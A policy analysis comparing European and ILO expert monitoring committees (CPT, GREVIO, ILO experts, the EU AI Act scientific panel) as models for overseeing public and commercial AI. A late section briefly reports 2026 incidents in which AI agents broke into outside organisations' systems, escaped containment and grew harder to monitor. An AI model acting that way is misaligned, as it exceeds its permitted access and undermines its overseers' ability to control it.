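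By 12 October 2026 the CPT (2026) had made 568 visits, 317 of them periodic and 251 at shorter notice or for a particular purpose. In 2025 it made a record 22 visits, which took 208 days and included 74 prisons and 69 police and other law enforcement establishments. CPT's *35th General Report* (2026) notes that special funds from member states after the pandemic and a German contribution paid for four additional visits. The committee monitors more than 40 countries and would have made about 18 visits without this money.

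### Confidentiality in exchange for access

Governments accept these visits partly because they control what the public learns. The CPT's report and all the information it gathers are confidential unless the government asks for publication. A ministry can let outsiders inspect its worst prison without the findings appearing in the press soon afterwards.

Most governments eventually agree to publish. By the end of 2025, about nine in ten of the reports the CPT had sent to governments were public. Twenty countries have agreed to publish all future reports automatically, including the United Kingdom and Latvia, which did so in early 2026. Of the 46 reports still secret at the end of 2025, 23 were on Russia and seven on Türkiye.

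The Russian case shows how badly the bargain can work for the public. The CPT visited Russia 30 times between 1998 and 2021 and wrote 27 reports, of which the government released four. Russian officials could read the other 23, but prisoners' families and lawyers could not. The committee may still have improved conditions in some prisons, but people outside the government have little means of finding out.

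GREVIO takes the opposite approach. The state report, the shadow reports and the final evaluation are all public, although GREVIO describes its evaluation as a confidential dialogue. It gives up the power to make unannounced visits, but a reluctant government cannot keep its findings secret.

### The public statement as a sanction

If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve the situation, the CPT can make a public statement, but it must first give the government an opportunity to respond, and two-thirds of its members must then vote for the statement. The CPT has made twelve such statements. The CPT's *Public statements* lists eleven, from the first on Turkey in 1992 to one on Azerbaijan in July 2024, and the twelfth, on Russia, followed in November 2024. Five of the statements were about Russia, two each were about Turkey and Bulgaria, and one each was about Greece, Belgium and Azerbaijan.

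CPT's *Public statement concerning Azerbaijan* (2024) explains how the committee reached that point. During a visit in December 2022, the committee found widespread physical ill-treatment by the police, including some torture, and almost no progress on its earlier recommendations. It opened the procedure in July 2023 and proposed talks with ministers. Azerbaijan agreed to meet in January 2024, cancelled four days before the meeting, and did not answer a second invitation.

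On 4 June 2024 the CPT told Azerbaijan's government that it would visit police detention facilities a week later. The government replied that it would not give the delegation access to places of detention or let it interview detainees confidentially, and did not invoke any of the permitted grounds for objecting. The CPT called this an unprecedented violation, made its statement on 3 July and attached its report on the 2022 visit, which the government had not agreed to release.

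In September 2025 the CPT returned to Azerbaijan and spent nearly two weeks visiting police detention centres, prisons and psychiatric hospitals. The two sides held talks in April 2026, according to the CPT's *News 2026* (2026). The public statement may have helped restore access, but Azerbaijan could also have had unrelated diplomatic reasons for letting the committee return.

Russia remained a Party to the torture convention, which is also open to non-members, after its expulsion from the Council of Europe in 2022. But it made no arrangements for further visits and did not answer the CPT's questions, including some about the death in prison of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In its *Public statement concerning the Russian Federation* (2024), the CPT acknowledged that it could not assess the treatment of detainees without visiting them. The committee has a right of access, but it relies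 on the state to let it in and cannot force entry.

### Visiting an agency that uses AI

An AI committee could copy either design. At the welfare office, where software wrongly flags 9,000 households a year, a committee like GREVIO would rely on written evidence and a few days of meetings in the capital, and could publish its findings even if the government objected. But if it took as long as the Ukraine evaluation, about 32,000 more households would wrongly lose their payments between the questionnaire and the report.

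A committee like the CPT would start by asking the government for a list of every public office that uses AI to make decisions about people. Many governments might not have such a list, and the committee could report that as a finding. It would then announce a visit to the country but go to a welfare office without telling the manager in advance. There it could copy the software's logs, read case files and interview caseworkers without their supervisors present.

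Suppose the government says that a caseworker carefully reviews every flag before stopping a payment. The visitors draw 200 of the year's flags at random and find that in 180 of them the caseworker approved the suspension in less than a minute. With a sample of that size, the share for the whole year very probably lies between 86 and 94 per cent. Caseworkers are therefore approving most suspensions without the careful review the government described. In private, several of them explain that their manager expects sixty decisions an hour.

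The CPT often meets the same gap between rules and practice. In its *35th General Report*, it complains that some governments answer findings of police violence by quoting the laws that forbid it, as if this proved the violence could not have happened. An AI ministry could easily answer findings in the same way, by quoting its rules on human review. Logs and private interviews would make that answer much harder to defend.

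The visitors would need different skills. An experienced inspector can see that four men are sharing a six-square-metre cell, but detecting discrimination would require a statistician to compare flag rates and an engineer to check whether the logs were complete. The torture convention allows outside experts to join visits, although a government may refuse a particular person in exceptional cases. Under an AI treaty, governments would probably use such a veto against engineers who work for a supplier's competitor, sometimes with good reason.

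Surprise visits would also matter less to an AI committee than they do in prisons, where guards can clean a cell or move an injured detainee before visitors arrive. An office could change its software's settings overnight, but its logs should still show how it treated people last year, provided that it kept them and nobody altered them. A duty on public bodies to preserve logs might therefore be more useful to the committee than the right to visit unannounced.

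An AI committee should be required to publish its conclusions, with personal files, security weaknesses and genuine trade secrets kept confidential, rather than copy the CPT's confidentiality in full. Prisons are closed places, so governments can ask for confidentiality in return for letting outsiders in. An AI committee would mostly need ordinary administrative figures, which a government has less reason to keep secret. Claimants may also need the findings to challenge their own suspensions.

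### When the system belongs to a company abroad

The comparison with prisons fails when the important evidence is in another country. The welfare office might do no more than send claimants' details to a foreign company and receive a risk score in return. The visitors could see the details, the scores and what the caseworkers did with them, which would be enough to calculate how often the software flags immigrants. But they could not inspect the model, the data the company used to build it or the tests the company ran before selling it.

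Private ownership alone need not prevent inspections. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, the CPT can visit a private institution if a public authority ordered the detention. An AI treaty could likewise cover a contractor that helps a public office make decisions. Jurisdiction is the harder problem, because a government can give inspectors access only to places it controls.

The CPT already deals with a version of this problem, since some countries hold their prisoners abroad. During its 2025 visit to Liechtenstein, it also visited prisons in Austria and Switzerland to interview people sentenced by Liechtenstein's courts. It could do this because Austria and Switzerland are Parties to the same convention. Denmark plans to use a prison in Kosovo, which is not a Party, but the CPT can visit Kosovo under a separate agreement with the United Nations mission there.

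An AI committee would often have no such arrangement. If the supplier's home country had not joined the treaty, the company could refuse to meet the visitors. The welfare ministry could avoid some of this difficulty by buying only from suppliers that accept inspection in their contracts, and the treaty could require governments to do so. A small country might struggle to impose that condition on a large software company, but several countries buying together would have a better chance.

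Software also changes more often than buildings do. The CPT can return to a prison after three years and check whether the cells are still overcrowded, but a supplier might replace its model several times in that period, perhaps without telling the welfare office. A committee that found discrimination in one version would have to test the current one to find out whether the problem remained.

### Have expert committees driven states away?

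Two countries have left these treaties. Türkiye, the first country to ratify the Istanbul Convention, withdrew by presidential decree in March 2021, with effect from 1 July. The president's communications directorate claimed that the treaty had been hijacked by people who wanted to normalise homosexuality, which it said conflicted with Türkiye's social and family values. It did not blame GREVIO or the burden of monitoring, but the withdrawal ended GREVIO's authority over the country, which shows how much a committee depends on support for its treaty.

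Russia's departure from the torture convention is more closely connected to the committee. Russian officials said the country was leaving because the Council of Europe had blocked the election of Russian members to the CPT, according to Meduza's *Putin signs law finalizing Russia’s withdrawal from European anti-torture convention* (2025). In its *Press release on the public statement of the European Committee* (2024), the Russian Foreign Ministry had already complained that Russia was not represented on the committee and denied that the country had failed to cooperate. Russia gave formal notice on 30 October 2025, and its withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026.

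The complaint about representation fits poorly with the treaty, since CPT members do not represent their countries. The vacant seat did not prevent visits. At the end of 2025 the seats for Bulgaria, Hungary and Georgia were vacant too, and the CPT had visited Hungary and Georgia that year. But if an AI committee had members from only some Parties, the others could make similar complaints, particularly if their governments had no vote in the body that elected the members.

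All 46 members of the Council of Europe still belong to the torture convention, so strong powers of access do not necessarily keep states out. Türkiye left the convention on violence against women, whose experts need its consent for an inquiry visit, but stayed in the torture convention, whose experts can enter its police stations. By the end of 2025 the CPT had visited Türkiye 36 times, more than any other country. Confidentiality may have made these visits easier to accept. The CPT's report on a 2018 visit to Turkish psychiatric hospitals and care homes became public only in October 2026.

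## The International Labour Organization's committee of experts

The oldest committee of this kind belongs to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for working conditions, and has examined governments' reports since 1927. At the ILO, unions and employers' associations can comment on a government's report, vote alongside governments and start some cases themselves, whereas charities can send evidence to GREVIO but have no vote on what happens next.

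The ILO has 187 member states. Each sends officials, a workers' representative and an employers' representative to the International Labour Conference, which meets in Geneva every June and adopts labour treaties called conventions. Between sessions, a Governing Body of 28 governments, 14 employers and 14 workers runs the organisation.

### Who the experts are and how they work

The Committee of Experts on the Application of Conventions and Recommendations dates from 1926. It began with eight members and has had 20 since the 1970s. The ILO's Director-General proposes candidates, and the Governing Body appoints them for three-year terms, renewable up to a total of 15 years, as Nunes Chaib explains in *Committee of Experts on the Application of Conventions and Recommendations* (2017). Members serve in a personal capacity and should know labour law or international law. Most have been male jurists.

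Governments report on the conventions they have ratified. In 2017 they reported every three years on the most important ones, such as those on forced labour and discrimination, and every five years on the rest. A government must send a copy of its report to the main unions and employers' associations in its country. These groups can send the ILO their own comments, much like shadow reports. The experts consider whether the government has answered any major point in those comments.

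The committee's twenty experts meet in November and December. In the first week, each works alone on the files that ILO staff have assigned. In the second, the whole committee discusses the results and tries to agree on wording. The experts could not review so many reports without a great deal of help, so the committee's independence depends partly on the staff who prepare the files.

At first the experts mainly compared national laws with the treaties. In the 1940s the ILO asked them to examine practice as well, and required governments to supply information from their labour inspectors. An AI committee would need similar information from national oversight bodies.

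### Direct requests and observations

The experts can respond to a government's report with a direct request or an observation. They use direct requests to ask for more information or raise technical points, and observations to address serious or persistent failures or credit a government with progress. Observations appear in the committee's annual report, while the ILO publishes direct requests separately.

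Like GREVIO, the experts grade their findings with a fixed vocabulary. They express "satisfaction" when a government has fixed a problem they had raised, and "regret" or "concern" when it has failed to act, adding "deeply" or "gravely" in bad cases. They can also attach a footnote to request an early report, or a double footnote to ask the government to give the next Conference a detailed explanation.

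Two exchanges about strike law, neither connected with technology, illustrate the quieter method. The experts asked Kiribati to amend its strike legislation, and by 2022 the government had told them it had done so, according to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). They asked the Comoros what its law on strikes contained. The government answered that its labour code was adapted to the spirit of the treaty and recognised the right to strike.

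Since 1964 the experts have kept a list of cases in which a government acted on their comments. Nunes Chaib treats the list as evidence of influence, but notes that it may have grown partly because states have ratified more conventions. The list also cannot show which governments would have changed their laws anyway.

### The public hearing

Each June a second committee, the Conference Committee on the Application of Standards (the "standards committee"), discusses some of the experts' observations in public. Its members represent governments, unions and employers. There are far too many observations to discuss them all, so the workers' and employers' groups negotiate a list, which as of 2017 normally had 25 cases. In each case the government concerned explains itself, delegates respond, and the committee can recommend what the government should do.

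The Istanbul Convention similarly divides the work between GREVIO and the Committee of the Parties, but only diplomats sit on the Committee. At the ILO, an official who describes an inspection service as well run may have to listen to a union leader from the same country who has dealt with that service for years.

Without waiting for the next report, unions and employers can file a "representation" alleging that a government has failed to apply a convention it ratified. If the Governing Body accepts it, a small committee of government, employer and worker members examines the case. The Committee on Freedom of Association, which has members from the same three groups, handles most complaints about union rights.

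In the gravest cases, the Governing Body can appoint a commission of inquiry after a complaint from Conference delegates or from another state that has ratified the same convention. If the government ignores the commission's recommendations, the Conference can take action against it under Article 33 of the ILO's constitution, which is the ILO's strongest measure. The Conference used Article 33 against Belarus in 2023 over its treatment of trade unions. IndustriALL's *ILO Platform Workers Convention 2026 Explained* (2026) reports that Belarus was before the standards committee again in June 2026, so the measure had not settled the matter.

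### May the experts interpret a treaty?

When the ILO created the committee, it gave the experts "no judicial capacity" and no competence to interpret conventions. The restriction proved hard to observe, because an expert judging whether a ban on strikes breaches a convention must first decide what the convention means.

The dispute was over Convention No. 87 of 1948, on freedom of association, which does not mention strikes. In 1959 the experts suggested that a strike ban might conflict with it. Employers began to object in 1989. By 1992 the experts had concluded that Article 3, which lets unions organise their own activities, covers strikes. In 2012 employers refused to discuss any case that involved the right to strike, and they and the workers could not agree on a list of cases. The standards committee heard none that year, so governments that the experts had criticised over unrelated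 matters also escaped a hearing.

The employers argued that the ILO's constitution reserves interpretation for the International Court of Justice. They also feared that outsiders would mistake the experts' views for binding law, and wanted the committee's reports to carry a warning that those views were not binding. Third World Network reports that the workers' group answered that any body supervising a treaty has to interpret it.

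The workers' general argument is stronger, since nobody can check compliance with a provision without interpreting it. But the employers had a narrower complaint that is harder to dismiss. After finding that the right exists, the experts went on to set detailed principles for its use, which the governments, employers and workers who adopted the convention had never voted on.

A joint declaration in 2015 did not settle the question, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*. The standards committee resumed its work but kept the right to strike out of its conclusions. In July 2023 the workers' group asked for the dispute to go to the Court, and on 10 November the Governing Body agreed.

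### What the Court said about the experts

In its opinion of 21 May 2026, the Court found by ten votes to four that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike.

The judges started from the text. Article 3 refers to unions' "activities" and "programmes", a strike is an activity in the ordinary sense of the word, and nothing in the convention excludes it. Most of the states that had ratified the convention agreed with this reading, but some had objected, so the judges could not rely on common agreement. Two UN human rights treaties that nearly all of those states have also joined pointed towards a right to strike. The records of the 1948 negotiations were inconclusive.

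The Court turned to the ILO's supervisory bodies only after reaching its answer, and used their views as confirmation. It held that it may give those views "great weight", as it had done with a UN human rights committee's in 2010, because both kinds of body monitor how states apply a treaty, but that it is "in no way obliged" to follow them. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice* interprets this as support for the committees' standing, which it is, although the judges would have reached the same result without the experts.

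The Court also drew on replies to the experts' routine letters, known as direct requests. It needed to know the views of the four states that had ratified Convention No. 87 but neither of the two UN treaties. For the Comoros and Kiribati, it found the evidence in these replies.

The Court did not decide whether the experts are entitled to interpret conventions. The workers' letter of July 2023 had asked this, including whether the experts may specify the limits of the right to strike, but the Governing Body removed the question before it voted, and the judges declined to restore it. They also did not define the content of the right or the conditions for using it. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* predicts that the past decisions of the Committee on Freedom of Association will fill that gap.

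The experts interpreted the treaty correctly, but employers can still argue that the committee exceeded its mandate. The Court's advisory opinion is also not formally binding. The Governing Body was due to discuss follow-up in November 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion Recognizes the Right to Strike*.

An AI committee would face this problem sooner, because AI treaties use even more general language. A welfare ministry criticised for its slow appeals could reply that the treaty has no rule on how quickly appeals must be decided. If the treaty explicitly allowed the committee to issue general recommendations, as GREVIO can, the committee could avoid a dispute like the ILO's, which took more than thirty years to reach a court.

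### The convention on platform work

Three weeks after the Court's opinion, the ILO adopted Convention No. 193, its first treaty on work arranged through apps and websites. It passed on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (De Stefano, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, 2026). According to Bot Populi, a website on digital policy, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it and fourteen others abstained. The abstaining governments included Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which have all signed the Council of Europe's AI convention.

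A year earlier, the United States, China and the employers' group had called the rules on software "mission creep" into commercial and competition law, according to Tech Policy Press' *The ILO Debate on Algorithmic Management Will Define Worker Rights*. The EU, the workers' group and Chile replied that algorithms are a labour matter because they set pay and hours.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers platforms that use automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work, whether by couriers on the street or translators at home. It protects the self-employed as well as employees. Article 13 requires governments to make platforms disclose their use of software that monitors or evaluates workers or generates decisions about their work. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives about this software before the work starts, including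 how far it affects working conditions or access to work. Under Article 14, governments must ensure that platforms use such systems responsibly and without violating fundamental rights at work, including freedom from discrimination.

Article 15 lets a worker ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms "working arrangements and access to work". She can also ask for a review if the platform withholds money it owes her, suspends or deactivates her account, or ends the relationship. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in both. Other articles prohibit deactivation on discriminatory or unlawful grounds, limit what platforms may do with personal data, and let workers ask to see, correct or erase it.

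De Stefano, who assisted the workers' group in the negotiations, describes Article 15 as providing "meaningful human review". The treaty's wording is weaker, because it provides for review only "as appropriate" and allows for differences between employees and the self-employed. A platform could also argue that a cut in the fee per delivery is not a change in "working arrangements", or that a decision requires an explanation only if it harms both working arrangements and access to work.

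The ILO had planned to adopt a Recommendation with more detailed guidance alongside the convention but ran out of time, according to RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives and the wider social economy. The experts will therefore have to work out what counts as an explanation or as appropriate human involvement, while their power to interpret conventions is still in dispute.

The convention takes effect twelve months after two states ratify it, so it cannot bind anyone before June 2027. News reports up to autumn 2026 mention no ratification. BWI's *Mauritius* reports that unions in Mauritius met the labour minister in September to press for ratification.

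A state that has joined can first withdraw ten years after the convention enters into force, and withdrawal takes another year, so it cannot leave as quickly as Türkiye left the Istanbul Convention. A government that ratified Convention No. 193 early and then disliked the experts' findings would have to put up with them for about a decade.

### How a courier's complaint could reach Geneva

No real case can exist yet, so this example is invented. A delivery platform has 20,000 couriers in a country bound by the convention, and its software deactivates 2,000 accounts a year. In its first report, the government describes a new law that gives couriers the right to an explanation and a review. The couriers' union has collected 250 of the platform's explanations and sends them to the ILO. In 230 of them, the only reason given is the same sentence about "irregular activity".

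The experts would probably begin with a direct request. The union chose which letters to send, so the letters cannot show that the platform treats nine in ten couriers this way. The experts would want to know how many couriers asked for a review, how many got their accounts back, and who carried out the reviews. If the labour ministry replies that it does not collect such figures, the experts could publish an observation that a stock sentence does not explain anything.

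The case might then go to the standards committee. The union's delegate would describe couriers who lost their income overnight. An employers' delegate might reply that fuller explanations would help fraudsters, and that the convention obliges governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. Those are fair objections to disclosing the software's thresholds, but much less persuasive as reasons not to tell a courier that someone used her account from two phones at 6.40 p.m. on 3 May. The committee could recommend that the government require specific reasons and collect the missing figures, but it could not restore any accounts.

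The timing would depend on how the experts responded. If they immediately made an observation with a double footnote, a hearing could follow about six months later. They reserve double footnotes for serious, persistent or urgent problems, and a first complaint about form letters might not qualify. If they sent a direct request and waited for the next regular report, five years could pass under the 2017 schedule, and the software would deactivate another 10,000 accounts in that time. The union could file a representation instead of waiting.

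### People without a union to speak for them

This system depends on organisations that know the workplace and have a right to be heard, but many platform workers are self-employed and belong to no union. The convention partly recognises this. A government may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where there are "special problems of a substantial nature", but it must consult the organisations that represent them, where these exist, and include their views in its first report to the ILO.

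A warehouse worker whose employer uses the same software as a delivery platform has none of the new rights. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* examines this gap. Older conventions may help a little. For example, if recruitment software rejects women more often than equally qualified men, a union can already raise the matter under the 1958 discrimination convention in any country that has ratified it.

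The households that the welfare office wrongly cut off are in a weaker position, because in most countries they have no equivalent of a union, and the ILO's procedures are for labour matters. An AI treaty that copied those procedures would have to specify who may act for people affected by public software. Equality bodies, human rights institutions and legal aid charities are the obvious candidates.

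The experts can also look beyond individual complaints through a General Survey, which compares law and practice on a subject chosen by the Governing Body. It covers all member states, including those that have not ratified the convention concerned. A survey on automated management could therefore include the United States and New Zealand, whose governments voted against Convention No. 193, and show which countries give workers a right to an explanation and whether labour inspectors enforce it. It would be much less useful for finding out whether AI is reducing employment among young people.

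## The European Union's scientific panel under the AI Act

The scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. The European Union can enforce the Act against companies, whereas GREVIO, the CPT and the ILO's experts review governments and cannot enforce their findings.

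The panel can formally warn the AI Office about a company's model, and the Commission can then demand documents from the company, fine it or take the model off the market. The panel cannot take any of these steps itself.

### Sixty experts and who chooses them

Article 68 of the Act requires the European Commission to set up the panel and lists its tasks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and allows up to 60 members. The Commission selects them through a public call, based on their expertise in AI, its impacts or fields such as fundamental rights. Each EU country should have one to three nationals on the panel if suitable people apply, as should Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the EU's single market. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries.

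Members serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The regulation does not limit the number of renewals, whereas GREVIO's members can serve only two terms. Panel members who want to stay on need the Commission's approval every two years.

The panel's conflict-of-interest rules mostly concern members' ties to companies. During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including through close family, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. But the regulation sets no waiting period before or after a term, so an engineer could join the panel the month after leaving an AI company, or take a job with one as soon as her term ends.

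The Commission is also closely involved in the panel's daily work. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair on the members' recommendation and assigns each task, usually to a lead expert (the rapporteur) and two contributors. It pays them if the AI Office requested the work. Members may prepare a warning on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no fee for this.

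### Advice to Brussels and to national authorities

Most of the panel's tasks concern general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel helps the AI Office develop tests of what models can do and advises on which ones carry "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

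The panel can also help market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. If one of them were investigating the welfare office whose software wrongly flags 9,000 households a year, but had no statistician to analyse the logs, it could ask the AI Office for the panel's help. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the panel's workload, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors, and the country may have to pay for their time.

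This could be very useful to a small country. But the panel's members mostly specialise in general-purpose models, and the Commission might reasonably reserve them for work on those models. A fraud-detection system that a local contractor built for one ministry would probably be a low priority.

### What a qualified alert requires

The panel's most important power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. Article 90 of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 90*, allows the panel to issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground could apply, for instance, if a provider has understated the computing power used to train its model.

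The panel can issue an alert on suspicion, without proving that the model has harmed anyone or that the provider has broken the law. The alert must give a contact point for the provider, describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and include any other information the panel considers relevant.

The panel can issue an alert only if a majority of its members vote for it, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are full. Abstaining or missing the vote therefore has the same effect as voting against. The Commission has no veto at this stage.

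The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start once the panel supplies it. *Recital 163*, part of the Act's introductory text, describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 90 is weaker, because it allows the European Commission to use its powers after an alert but does not require it to. A recital helps to explain a law but cannot add such a requirement.

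### An invented alert, from suspicion to remedy

Suppose a company outside the EU releases a new version of a model that the Commission already classifies as carrying systemic risk. Three panel members test it at their university on a copy of a hospital's computer network. The new version breaks in on 14 of 20 attempts, compared with two of 20 for the previous version. Hospitals in twelve EU countries use the same network software.

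The three researchers would like to see the company's own safety tests. Article 91(3) lets the panel ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but only a rapporteur can submit the panel's request, and at least 20 members, a third of the panel, must support it. Members working on their own initiative would apparently first need the Commission to appoint one of them as rapporteur. The AI Office could still refuse the request, and if it agreed, only the rapporteur and two contributors could read the company's documents. The other 57 members would have to vote on evidence they had not seen. The researchers decide to rely on their own tests.

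On 1 March 2027 the panel votes, and 34 members support an alert. They send it two days later through a secure website. On 10 March the AI Office asks for the full test logs, which the researchers provide on 24 March. The AI Office now has until 7 April to decide, five weeks after it received the alert.

The panel has no power to decide anything after it sends the complete alert. If the AI Office closes the case, the regulation does not require it to explain why. Before acting, the Office must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which consists of member state representatives.

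In this example, the Commission sends the company a request under Article 91 for its test results, information on the model's safeguards and the number of its customers in the EU. The Commission could fine the company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion.

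The company replies that its model succeeded in only three of 20 attempts, because the version sold to customers has a filter that blocks many attacks. To check this, the AI Office can consult the Board and evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can also appoint outside experts, including panel members, to run the tests. If the evaluation would compromise a member's independence on a panel task, the Commission must give that task to someone else. It would also be sensible not to ask the three researchers to check their own findings.

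The evaluators make 200 attempts against the version that customers use, and 60 succeed. This success rate is twice the company's but well below the researchers'. Under Article 93, the Commission can now ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise on which measure to choose, but the Commission decides and has to defend its decision if the company challenges it in court.

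### What the panel has done since June 2026

The European Commission invited applications in June 2025 and took almost a year to appoint the panel. It announced all 60 members on 1 June 2026 in its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's power to issue alerts began on 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*.

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists members from all 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland, but nobody from Liechtenstein. Eleven members come from other countries, one fewer than the rules allow. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI governance, chairs the panel. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Most members are academics, and their listed expertise is largely technical, in subjects such as testing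 models, cyberattacks and measuring computing power.

The panel's first serious work followed a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control over AI, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

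The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to both companies. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

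The panel did this without a qualified alert. The incidents were already in the news, so the AI Office did not need a formal warning about them. An alert would matter more if the experts knew something that officials had missed or were reluctant to pursue.

The Commission's page on the panel, as updated on 5 November, and its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November list no alerts or formal opinions. The panel could still have issued an alert, since the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from material such as trade secrets, but does not specifically mention alerts. At the November meeting, members were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, dangerous weapons and loss of control.

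The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is testing them. The Act generally excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the Commission has no power over an unreleased model, even one that has hacked a European hospital. The panel could still warn the AI Office, but the warning might not lead to an enforceable request.

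Panel member Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but might not cover similar incidents in future. Members can evidently criticise the law under their own names, although they must not reveal confidential information from their panel work.

### The new timetable

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act shortly before the panel gained its main power. It took effect on 27 July 2026 but did not change the articles on alerts, information requests and model evaluations, so the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned.

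The Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Rules for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, which were due to apply in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI systems in products that already need safety approval will apply from 2 August 2028.

The welfare office would have until 2 August 2030 to comply if it installed its software before December 2027 and did not significantly change it. In the 32 months between those dates, the software would wrongly flag another 24,000 households. Laws on discrimination and data protection would still apply, but the national authority would have less reason to ask the panel for help under the AI Act.

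Some requests for the panel's help could come sooner. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A company whose image generator can produce such images may have to show that it has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. Panel members could help a national authority judge whether a filter meets that standard.

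The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and impose daily penalties. It may hire outside experts to help, but the Omnibus does not require it to choose them from the panel.

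Staffing may decide how much of this work gets done. In spring 2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was being criticised for the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations. An office short of engineers might struggle to assess a complex alert in two weeks, and closing an alert takes much less work than evaluating a model.

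In November several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter about this problem. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the strictest duties on AI companies depend on the companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations. Panel members could design the checks, but the AI Office would still need people to carry them out.

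### Independence from companies and from the Commission

The rules protect the panel better from AI companies than from the Commission, which chooses the members, assigns their paid work, and decides whether to renew their terms and what to do about their alerts. If the panel issued an alert about an American model while the Commission was negotiating a trade agreement with the United States, officials might prefer to close the alert quietly.

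The AI Office must give the panel reasons if it refuses an information request, and must regularly report to the Board on such requests. It does not have to give reasons or report to the Board when it closes an alert from the panel. A national authority that asks the AI Office to act against a company under its supervision is in a stronger position than the panel, because the Omnibus entitles it to a decision within four months, with reasons if the AI Office declines to act.

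The panel's members have some protection. The Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone, and the Commission cannot stop 31 of them from issuing an alert. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to dismiss a member for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but does not list unwelcome advice as a reason. Many members also have established careers outside the panel and would lose little if the Commission did not renew their terms.

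The main argument for tying the panel to the Commission is that only a regulator can compel a company to disclose information. A committee like GREVIO would depend on the company's goodwill. By late November, less than two months after their special meeting, panel members had put questions to two American companies through the AI Office. The Commission can fine the companies if they give false answers to a formal request under Article 91.

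This is a good reason for the panel to work closely with the Commission, but it does not justify all of the Commission's control. For example, the European Parliament could choose some of the members without weakening the Commission's power to demand documents. The AI Office could also give written reasons for closing an alert, inform the Board, and publish a short summary once doing so would no longer help hackers. The Commission could probably add these three duties by revising its implementing regulation, without reopening the AI Act.

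### Advice on models, but no review of governments

The panel has no mandate to judge whether member states comply with the Act. It helps national authorities that ask, but it cannot investigate a government that sets up its authority late or gives it only two inspectors. The Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply EU law, but such cases are slow, and the Commission decides whether to bring them.

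Governments missed their own deadlines for setting up national authorities. The Omnibus cites these delays, along with delays in technical standards, as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, so the people those rules would protect have to wait longer.

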